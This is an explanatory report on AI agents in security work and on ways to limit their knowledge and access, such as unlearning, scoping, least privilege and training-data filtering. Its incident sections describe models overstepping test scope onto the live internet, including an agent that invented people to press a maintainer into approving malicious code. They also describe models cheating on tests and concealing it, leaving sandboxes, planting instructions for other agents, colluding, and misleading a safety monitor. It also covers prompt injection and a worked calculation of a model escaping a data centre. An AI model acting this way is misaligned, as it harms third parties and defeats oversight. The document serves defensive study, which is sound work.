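A hospital could easily get this wrong. It might withhold the addresses of its live systems to stop the model from attacking them, but then the model would not recognise those systems if it reached them by accident. Or it might repeat Anthropic's mistake by telling the model that it is working on a copy of the network when one machine still connects to a ward.

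Telling the model once which systems are in scope may not be enough. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so late in a run, an instruction given at the start would have been many turns earlier.

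### The UK institute's tests

AISI's incident is harder to blame on false information, because the institute had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in late July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT‑5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

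In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it describes several of the agent's failures as narrow because an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, stopped it. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

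AISI attributes the misbehavior partly to the difficulty of the task and to a faulty prompt that, in some runs, made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but nobody had told the agents what was allowed on the open internet. AISI cannot say how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

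Less dramatic rule-breaking is more widespread. Every model AISI had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests by doing something forbidden or out of scope to complete the task. According to Axios, GPT‑5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often didn't admit it when questioned afterwards.

In independent evaluations, GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, also created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks against the maintainers of open-source projects. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, draws its account of these evaluations from OpenAI's system card, the report that a developer publishes about its tests of a new model.

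OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. Socket reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in that test, and Astra never did. Astra did not repeat its perfect score when it faced different temptations.

### What the missing safeguards mean for ordinary use

These rates do not apply to a hospital that uses a public model to review code. Anthropic ran its classifiers on the three incidents it had studied closely, and they would have blocked all three almost immediately because the instructions described an attack. Without the instructions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the models' turns. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software around its public products could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100. Both developers tested their own safeguards, after they knew what had gone wrong.

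The reassurance is weaker for a hospital that wants a penetration test. Anthropic leaves its classifiers out of cyber tests because they flag so much of the work, and they would flag much of a real penetration test too. A vetted customer using a more permissive model has less of this protection, so its conditions are closer to those in which the incidents happened.

A different safeguard, which reviews each action before an agent takes it, may suit such work better because it does not have to block the whole task. Anthropic's version would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's attack looked like a normal exercise, which the reviewer had instructions not to block.

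Newer models also behave better, though not perfectly. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the true rates are probably lower. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only when they had written that the environment was fake, which it was. It is hard to know what they would do if they wrongly believed this, as Mythos 5 did.

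Some models also try to cross boundaries outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering jobs that a model could not finish without leaving its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to leave about 60% of the time, Opus 5 did so 15% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never did.

### People who mislead a model

Attackers deliberately give models false information, as Anthropic had done by accident. In September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be the espionage campaign in which AI did most of the tactical work. It made the campaign public that November. TheBlaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reports that the attackers, who apparently had links to China, had tricked Claude with extended role-play. This was a real operation rather than a test, and the users intended the harm.

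The campaign shows why a model's good intentions offer limited protection against misuse. If a model will attack only when it believes the attack is legitimate, a criminal needs a convincing story, which the model usually can't check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including further cyber operations.

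### Hostile text

Prompt injection is hard to avoid in security work because the model has to examine suspicious material. Malware can contain messages addressed to an AI analyst. Even a login record can carry hostile text, because the system records whatever username someone enters when trying to log in. A hospital can't tell a security model to ignore files from possible attackers, the way it could tell an office assistant to ignore messages from unknown senders.

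Models now write such text themselves. AISI describes an agent in the UK tests that planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Text can also influence a model without any hidden command, as when OpenAI's agents read each other's notes and joined in.

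The same weakness affects AI systems that supervise other AI systems. One of Anthropic's monitors looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. When it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions during the PyPI incident, because the repeated claims that everything was simulated had misled it too. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, their results and the user's messages, it flagged about 50%. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first should therefore consider showing the second model the first model's actions without its reasoning.

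Developers are making some progress against hijacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly more robust to planted instructions than GPT‑5.6 Sol. But even a low success rate can be dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. If a planted instruction works once in 200 attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who gets 100 of them in front of the model has about a 39% chance that at least one will work. The hospital can reduce the damage by having one model read suspicious files on a machine where it can't change anything. This is harder to arrange for an agent that repairs live systems, because it needs to read untrusted text and can also act on it.

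## What does it mean to limit what a model knows, and why might it help?

A hospital that uses one model to read suspicious files and another to repair live systems is limiting what each model can reach. It could also limit what each model knows by restricting the model's weights, its context, or the tools that add information to its context.

### Weights, context and tools

The weights contain knowledge that is useful for work on the hospital's records system, including the programming language, the reasons for checking the length of a name, and perhaps published techniques for using a missing check to break in. Only someone who can retrain the model can change this knowledge. A hospital that rents a model over the internet has to accept the weights as they are or pick another model.

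The context might include source code, a map of the hospital's network or a password. The hospital controls most of this and can leave out parts of it without retraining the model. But a model that saves notes, as OpenAI's agents did, can keep some of the material after the job ends.

A model's tools determine what else can get into its context. With web search, a model can look up an attack technique that its training left out. With a file browser, it can find a password that somebody left in a settings file. OpenAI's agents found their Hugging Face credentials online. So gaps in the weights or the context don't help much if the model's tools can fill them.

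A password is a special case because knowing it also grants access. A model can still explore a network slowly without a map, but it needs the password to get in unless it finds a way around the login.

### Facts and skills

The factory password of a particular router is a fact, and a programmer who has never seen it can't work it out by reasoning. But a good programmer might find a flaw they had never heard of by using a skill, such as following a number through the code and noticing that it could go below zero.

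In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, Stephen Casper (2023) listed facts, skills, and tendencies such as dishonesty among the things a developer might want to remove from a model. He noted that researchers had mostly worked on editing facts and tendencies, and that he knew of little work on skills.

Facts and skills are hard to separate because, as Fabien Roger (2024) points out in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, skills also depend on information. Nobody can write Python without knowing its syntax, and he thought the models of the time could not have invented recursion (having a function call itself) if they had never seen it. A developer might therefore remove a skill by removing the patterns it depends on. This could plausibly work for specialised attack techniques, but it is harder for the skill of finding flaws, because a programmer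 who understands why a length check is there already understands what goes wrong without it.

### Removal and suppression

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish removing an ability from suppressing it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is suppression, because the knowledge stays in the weights. Steering, which adjusts the signals inside a model as it runs, is also suppression because it doesn't change the weights. Filtering the training data and some kinds of unlearning aim to leave the model without the knowledge, though the paper cites evidence that "unlearned" knowledge can come back.

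*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses "unlearning" for both forgetting and suppressing, so the term can mislead. When a developer announces that a model has unlearned hacking, a buyer still needs to ask which one the developer means.

Suppression can fail in several ways. Roger notes that a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) can bring out knowledge that an earlier test missed. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model, and Casper cites work in which ten examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. And refusal training mainly teaches a model how to respond to requests, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

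### The case for removing dangerous knowledge

Roger is mainly concerned with a model that tries to do harm on its own, though he thinks removing information from it would also help against misuse. His argument has three premises: some information is hard to rediscover, a model that lacks it is less able to do harm even if it tries, and testers can check that the information is missing.

Roger's clearest example of information that is hard to rediscover is virology, because a model can't deduce how a particular virus behaves. He also includes most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it. Known classes of software vulnerability are a weaker example, because he thinks a model could probably rediscover them with enough time to think. But current models do much of their long thinking in written text, so he expects removing this knowledge to help as long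 as somebody does at least basic monitoring of that text.

This condition is hard to meet in security work. A model reviewing the records system has to write about what happens when a message is too long, and a model reinventing an attack would write much the same thing, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever it saw such text would be useless. A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor, as Mythos 5's did in the PyPI incident.

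That incident also suggests a risk in removing facts about a model's situation. Roger has in mind facts such as who leads the company and what countermeasures it uses, and removing those would not have made Mythos 5 more confused. But a careless removal could also take out basic facts about the real internet, and Mythos 5 did harm partly because it failed to recognise real organisations.

The second premise does not depend on the model's intentions. One of Roger's illustrations is a model that wants to hack its way out of a data centre when 90% of the vulnerabilities it knows about are fake. Suppose that it picks one at random each time, that a real one always works, and that each fake one has a 50% chance of getting it caught. Its chance of getting out before anyone notices is

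0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

If all the vulnerabilities were real, it would get out on the first try.

A developer would have to train such a model on false information. Roger lists this as one hope for future methods, but reports that the simplest version did not work. He also worries that users would receive the false information. This would be a serious defect for a hospital, whose model would report flaws that do not exist. A model could also get around the trick, because false claims about software are easier to test than false claims about a virus. If it can get a copy of the target program, it can try every vulnerability there, discard the fakes, and use only a real one against the live system.

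The third premise is attractive because good intentions are hard to test. Testers can check whether a model has lost a set of facts by retraining it on some of them and seeing whether the others come back, as Roger and his co-author Aghyad Deeb did in an experiment. The retraining pushes the model to answer as well as it can, which makes it difficult for the model to hide what it knows.

One reader objected that this test may be too strict. If a developer removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the gap might be so distinctive that the model could fill it in after a little retraining. Someone replied that an attacker, or the model itself, might then be able to fill it in too. This seems right for security purposes, where it matters little whether the knowledge was still there or was just easy to restore.

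The test works less well for skills because it depends on facts being independent of one another, so that learning one does not help with the next. A model that practises on ten programs with missing length checks will get better at the eleventh, whether or not it had the skill before. Deeb and Roger left skill-based questions out of one of their question sets for this reason. The premise therefore holds best for facts, although much of the danger in cybersecurity comes from skill.

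### The exception for security work

Roger would remove information about known classes of software vulnerability from most AI systems, "except for AIs that are working on cybersecurity". The model that repairs the hospital's software falls under this exception, so his argument, taken at face value, supports removing hacking knowledge from the model that drafts the hospital's letters but not from the one that repairs its software.

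That would still be useful. Most uses of AI have nothing to do with security, and a letter-writing agent that follows a planted instruction would do less damage if it knew nothing about breaking into servers. Roger suggests a developer could offer variants of one model with different sets of knowledge. But the hospital would have to give its most sensitive work to the variant that knows the most about attacks.

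The exception may also be too broad. "Working on cybersecurity" includes both reading logs and breaking into a network, and these jobs may not all need the same knowledge. If a model can write good patches without knowing how to write exploits, the exception need only cover jobs that involve attacking something. But if finding, repairing and exploiting a flaw all take the same skill, the exception covers nearly everything a defender would want, and removing knowledge from the weights would be of little use for security work. The value of the methods in the rest of this subject depends mostly on which case is closer to the truth, which only experiments can settle.

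Roger also describes two limits of removing information. First, it cannot stop a model from putting permitted knowledge to a forbidden use. For example, it cannot make a model help students with hacking exercises but refuse criminals, because both need the same information. Second, it cannot stop a model from working out the missing information or reading it in its context. Roger expects this second problem to grow as models improve. He therefore recommends removal for a period in which AI systems are already very useful and very dangerous, but does not expect it to constrain systems vastly more capable than people.

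It is hard to tell how far into that period the models of 2026 are. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown vulnerability, but finding a new flaw of a familiar type is much easier than discovering a new type. Their training data presumably described flaws of the familiar type, so the incident is weak evidence of what they could have done without that knowledge.

### Models that know only what the job requires

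Casper had made a broader proposal a year earlier, that an AI system in a high-stakes setting should know only what it needs for its intended use. He calls this scoping. In active scoping, a developer removes a list of unwanted abilities, much as Roger suggests. In passive scoping, the developer lists what the model should be able to do and tries to make it incapable of everything else.

Passive scoping is attractive because nobody has to foresee the danger. Before January 2026, few people would have thought to guard against a model publishing a malicious package because it believed the internet was simulated. A model that could only review medical software might have been unable to do this anyway. However, Casper also expects passive scoping to reduce a model's general ability. A model trained on a narrow selection of text may not be capable enough for the job, and it may still learn to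 do harm from text that looks harmless.

He sets demanding conditions for success. The model should lack the ability in ordinary use, in unusual circumstances such as a rare language, under jailbreaks and after a small amount of retraining. It should do better than an ordinary model simply told to act ignorant, and it should remain good at its proper job. Ideally, it should also be unable to learn the ability from documents it is shown. This last condition is a problem for a security model, which often needs to read a report about a new kind of flaw and then look for that flaw in the hospital's code.

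A reader of the post also objected that a model that has learned only about harmless things cannot protect itself from people who mean harm. This matters in security work, because a model reviewing code is less likely to notice that a comment in the code is addressed to it if it has never come across prompt injection.

### Hard limits as a separate goal

Developers usually handle dangerous abilities as part of alignment, which means training a model to follow human intentions and values. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that controlling what a model can do should be a separate goal. What counts as good behaviour depends on the situation, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a lesson or an exercise. A hard limit would apply however the request was presented. For example, they would rule out detailed help with making a human pathogen deadlier, whatever the context.

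Cybersecurity has few such clear cases. Breaking into a hospital's server can be a crime or a service the hospital has paid for, depending on who agreed to it. A hard limit on every version of a model would therefore block legitimate work, but a hard limit on one version used for one job is easier to defend. For example, the model that writes the hospital's patches never needs to break into a server, no matter what anyone tells it.

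The paper describes three layers of control. Developers can choose the training data, change the model through further training, or put controls around the finished system. Data filtering has to catch nearly everything that teaches the unwanted ability, and a mistake may require retraining the model. Further training can leave the ability in place for someone to recover. Controls around the system do not work if people can download the weights and run the model without them. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend using all three layers.

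They answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no limits because it would never misuse its abilities. They reply that a model which judges by context can be wrong about the context, and the summer's incidents support this. The second is that knowledge in a large model is so interconnected that nobody can remove the dangerous part without damaging the rest. They concede that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making an ability more expensive to recover would still stop most attackers, who have limited money and skill.

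That reply is stronger for misuse than for the other dangers. A petty criminal may well give up if recovering the knowledge takes a week of specialist work. But an agent that runs unattended for 30 hours can make many more attempts, and the paper itself warns that large models may reassemble harmful knowledge from harmless pieces.

### Least privilege

The computer security principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but giving a program fewer permissions also gives people fewer ways to misuse it. The principle suits an untrusted model because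 applying it doesn't require judging whether the model is good or bad.

In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom applied the principle to AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend giving an agent only the tools on an approved list and credentials that expire when the job is done. The system should check the agent's permission at every request, because a permission granted at the start may no longer be appropriate later. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions. The agencies also advise using separate agents for separate functions and strictly controlling what passes between them.

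One of their examples is an agent that installs patches and can write to almost any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs. Denying it write access to the logs would have prevented this. Removing hacking knowledge from the agent's weights would not have, because deleting a file doesn't require any.

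Permissions can also depend on what the model has just read. Siddiqui and colleagues describe information-flow control, in which the system labels each piece of text in the context as trusted or untrusted. If an untrusted piece influences the model's output, the output is also labeled untrusted, and a fixed rule stops untrusted output from operating a sensitive tool. In the hospital, a planted comment in a supplier's code could then mislead the model but could not make it send anything out. This guarantee depends on the labels being correct. Working out which pieces of text influenced an output can also take more computation than producing the output did.

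Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A program that prints patients' wristbands does the same thing every day, so the hospital can list the access it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it works, and may find halfway through a repair that it needs a file nobody thought of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest granting extra rights for one subtask at a time and withdrawing them as soon as it ends. They also want a person to approve each action that has serious consequences, and they want people, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

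They are cautious about agents in general, and advise organisations to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Repairing a hospital's records system does not fit that description. In July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on minimum permissions but also said that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more freedom as evidence of their reliability builds up.

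The principle is harder to apply to a model's weights than to an agent's permissions. An administrator can list the permissions, withdraw one in seconds and confirm that it is gone, but nobody can yet list everything a model knows, and removing some of that knowledge may damage the rest.

### Four security jobs

The table shows what four kinds of security model would need if the hospital applied least privilege to knowledge as well as access. The entries are judgements about typical work, not measurements, and a particular job could need more or less.

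| Job | Programming | Known flaw types | Exploit writing | Client's network map | Live credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log analyst | Some | Some, mainly signs of an attack | No | Yes | Read-only access to logs |
| Patch writer | Yes | The type it is repairing, with variants | No | No | No |
| Code reviewer | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Penetration tester | Yes | Yes | Yes | The part it may attack | Test accounts that expire |

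The model's knowledge of programming, flaw types and exploit writing is mostly in its weights. The map and the credentials reach the model through its context or its tools, so the hospital can withhold them today.

The log analyst needs the map because traffic between two machines may be normal in one part of the network and alarming in another. It doesn't need to know how the attack worked to notice that somebody failed to log in and then created an account. But to see why the username "-2" matters, it may need to know that some programs treat text beginning with a hyphen as an option.

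A colleague could put the type of flaw in the patch writer's context along with the bug report. But a description that mentions only long names would not help the patch writer anticipate a length of −1, so the table includes variants. The patch writer can do all of this on an isolated copy of the code.

The code reviewer is the most doubtful case. To demonstrate the missing length check, it only has to send a message that crashes the program. An attacker has to choose the 136 extra bytes so that the program does what the attacker wants instead of crashing, which takes specialised knowledge of how the program arranges its memory. A developer might be able to leave that knowledge out and keep the rest. But the reviewer would then be worse at judging which flaws an attacker could use, and Stenberg already finds models weak at that.

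Judging by the table, different jobs also call for different limits. A code reviewer with extensive knowledge of attacks is fairly safe on a machine with no network connection and no passwords. The log analyst has a live connection and constantly reads text that attackers may have written, so limiting its knowledge of how to attack would help most.

Roger's exception applies in full to the penetration tester, and the hospital can't remove anything in the first three columns without spoiling the test. It can still restrict the map to the systems in scope, issue accounts that expire when the test ends, and have a person approve any step that would be hard to undo.

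## Can hacking knowledge be kept out of a model during training?

The hospital's log analyst and patch writer have little need to write exploits. The most direct way for a developer to keep that skill out of a model is data filtering, which means leaving the text that teaches it out of the training data. Researchers have tried this on biology, medicine and weapons, with encouraging results. Nobody appears to have published a proper test on hacking, so the case for filtering there depends largely on whether those results carry over.

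### How a filter works

A developer first has to define the unwanted subject, which for hacking might be "how to take control of a computer without permission". People or a strong AI model then label a sample of documents as wanted or unwanted. The filter often has two stages, because the training data may contain hundreds of millions of documents. First, a quick check against a word list keeps documents that contain no suspicious words. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained on the labelled sample, which gives each document a score between 0 and 1. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold and pretrains a new model on what is left.

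The choice of threshold matters because no classifier separates the two groups perfectly. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a collection of 1,000,000 teach hacking. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Hacking documents removed | Hacking documents missed | Useful documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,950 |
| 0.5 | 9,800 | 200 | 49,500 |
| 0.2 | 9,950 | 50 | 198,000 |

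Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes about 25 useful documents for each extra hacking document. Lowering it again to 0.2 removes 990 for each. The useful documents removed are the ones that look most like hacking material, such as a guide to checking the length of a message, so losing them would hurt patch writing more than losing most other documents.

It is hard to say how many documents a filter can safely miss, because models can learn from small fragments of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT‑2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase.

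### Biology and weapons

In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They wanted models without knowledge that could help somebody develop a biological weapon. As a safe stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to dangerous ones. Its biology part comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects, and a language model drew up the word list from these documents.

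About 92% of the pretraining documents passed the word list without further review. One version of the filter removed the other 8%. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it used a classifier to restore some of the documents the word list had caught. It therefore removed about 5% of the documents in that phase instead of 9%. Both versions were designed to remove too much rather than too little. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

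The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that stops a model from spotting the right answer by comparing the options. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning did not noticeably fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjusting the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

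The effect of those other methods also wore off quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. So a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own paperwork could accidentally undo protection added after training, but probably not protection that came from filtering the training data.

The experiment provides little evidence about the most capable models. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the public biology questions correctly, and none of the models went through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anybody who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make.

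Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Scores for prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge did not drop significantly. More aggressive filtering hurt ordinary chemistry and biology most. An aggressive hacking filter would presumably hurt programming most.

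Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test scores can be a poor predictor of how well it filters. They tested several classifiers on AI-written documents, and a large model given written instructions about what to flag scored best. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model answered the harmful questions slightly better than one trained without any filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the AI-written ones. A developer therefore can't be sure that a filter works without the expense of training a model on the filtered data.

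### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole. One web page in Rathi and Radford's data is about growing vegetables in water, but part of one sentence discusses pathogens in food. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, so that a model could learn from the rest of such a page without learning from the medical words.

Researchers tried two ways of filtering unwanted tokens out of training. In one, the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them. The second method had the stronger effect, though it leaves gaps in the text. To choose the tokens, the researchers trained a classifier that reads the text on both sides of a word, because a word like "virus" could be a medical or a computer security term.

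The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. They chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model that had received 1/7,000 of the training computation. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores dropped slightly in biology and did not drop in other subjects.

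The experiments also show the trade-off in the table above. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters removed more medical ability but also made the models worse at everything else, though larger models could make up for some of the loss. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding a few more labeling errors made filtering much less effective.

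A model can learn to refuse requests about a subject even when that subject was filtered out of its training data. After some training in refusing medical questions, the model trained with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think the model only has to notice that the words are unfamiliar. But their models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. If hacking worked the same way, a developer could teach a filtered model to refuse security questions in general, but would struggle to teach it to refuse requests for an exploit while still helping with a patch.

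### Training against the unwanted subject

Filtering doesn't stop a model from learning what it can about the unwanted subject from the remaining documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to prevent this by also using some of the removed documents as negative examples. They removed the fifth of the training text that looked most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that used the most medical of the removed documents and adjusted the weights to make the correct next token *less* likely. They call this suppression, although it starts with pretraining and doesn't hide something a finished model already knows.

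The test measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens and a DETER model needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many. The advantage was about threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with each larger model. General ability hardly changed, although the DETER model did somewhat worse on biology questions than the model with filtering alone.

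That factor of 20 multiplies a very low baseline. A tenth of a million tokens is about as much text as one novel, so the DETER model needed roughly 20 novels' worth of medical papers, which is still easy to manage for anyone able to fine-tune a model. In the same test, a token-filtered model needed 0.23 million tokens. Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 therefore describes how little the model learned from filtered data, not how hard it is to put the knowledge back, since a model can catch up quickly once it sees the right text.

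These figures come from a different test than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, and part of that skill is probably just knowing how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions, and facts may take much longer to relearn. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning and tested the models on medical questions, the DETER model kept scoring lower than the model with ordinary filtering, but by the end it scored no lower than a token-filtered model.

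They also found that one version of the method removed less medical knowledge than it first appeared to. Training software keeps a running record of past adjustments to guide the next ones. When the ordinary and reversed steps shared one record, the model seemed to know far less medicine, but nearly all of that extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the record also severely damaged the model's knowledge of biology, and keeping separate records avoided most of this damage.

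DETER would make labelling errors more serious in security work. An ordinary filter that mistakes a guide to safe programming for a hacking manual removes one useful document from the training data, whereas DETER would use the guide as a negative example and train the model to get safe programming wrong.

### Does this carry over to hacking?

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing data filtering on security text. It compares GRAM, a method that confines chosen knowledge to removable parts of a model, with 800-million-parameter models trained on filtered data. The security material filtered out was about 40 million tokens of research papers on security, networking and operating systems. The training data still included 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code and 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages.

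The filtered models became worse at predicting text on the withheld subjects. But the main results average the scores for security with those for virology, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and no experiment tested whether the models could find a flaw or break into a system. Models of that size would probably have failed such a test even if they had been trained on the papers.

The models may also have been trained on plenty of other security text. *RedSage* (2026), which describes a model built for cybersecurity, reports that a classifier run over a web collection of about 15 trillion tokens flagged 89.8 billion of them, or about 0.6%, as security text. If the same share held for the web pages that Roland and colleagues kept, those pages would contain about 80 million tokens of security text, twice as much as the papers they withheld. This is only a rough guess, because educational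 pages may contain less security text, and the classifier was meant to flag any security text, including text purely about defence.

Missing that much could undo most of the benefit. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, so unlabelled documents on the unwanted subjects stayed in the training data. The filtered model then predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. The GRAM model did only as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 60%.

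A better classifier could find more of the web pages that discuss hacking openly, but code is harder to filter. A change that adds a missing length check also shows where an attacker would have struck. Its commit message may say only "handle long names correctly", which no word list would catch. A programming textbook may explain, without mentioning attackers, how a program can misread a negative number as a huge one. A filter strict enough to remove all this would also remove much of the knowledge needed to write patches.

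O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering had worked well against scientific knowledge but unreliably against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering suits knowledge that is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. Many facts about particular exploits fit that description, but the skill of finding flaws does not, because a model can build it up from millions of ordinary programs. Rathi and Radford similarly note that their classifier looks for text *about* a subject, but a model may also gain an ability from text that never mentions that subject.

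Even measuring success would be difficult. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, in which the researchers judged 20 to be harmless. One asked which command changes the permissions of a file, and another asked which command compresses files. The model they tested started with 58% accuracy. If it lost all of the dangerous knowledge and none of the harmless kind, its expected score would be

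(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 30%.

A hacking filter that lowered the score to the 25% expected from guessing would have removed too much, including some ordinary knowledge of computers.

Putting the knowledge back would also probably be easier for hacking than for biology. A lot of security text is public, which weakens O'Brien and colleagues' hope that attackers will struggle to find good text for fine-tuning. The final RedSage collection has 11.7 billion tokens from the open web, nearly 40 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack, though much of it would be of little use to a criminal. A computer can also mark many hacking exercises by checking whether a program crashed or a hidden file was retrieved, so an attacker who had the weights could train the model on such exercises without expert help. Biology has no equally easy way to check whether a procedure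 works.

Filtering might still work for a narrower target. A developer could leave out collections of finished exploits, the source code of malware, and detailed instructions for turning a crash into control of a machine. Much of this material is specialised and easy to recognise, and the patch writer needs little of it. The model might still find and repair the missing length check without being able to exploit it. This is plausible but has not been shown. A model that is good at programming might work out the technique itself, and Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models may learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses.

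A convincing test would need two large coding models that differed only in whether their training data included this material. Researchers would measure how well each model finds flaws, writes patches and writes exploits, and how much retraining it takes to close the gap. They would also have to repeat the measurements after both models had practised on programming tasks, because that practice might restore some of the missing skill. Developers now use such practice heavily in the later stages of training, but none of the experiments above included it.

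Few people outside the large companies could pay for this. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies could do such research but are secretive about their training data. OpenAI has said it filtered the training data for a model whose weights it released in 2025, but it named biosecurity as its particular concern. O'Brien worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution for models that anyone can download, and he expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

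Filtering also produces only one version of a model. If the hospital wanted one model without exploit knowledge to write patches and another with it to do penetration testing, the developer would have to train two large models, which Anthropic calls prohibitively expensive. Rathi and Radford suggest training one filtered model and then adding the missing material to a copy for trusted users. They think this would be fairly cheap for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. The difference might be small for hacking, because so much of the material is public.

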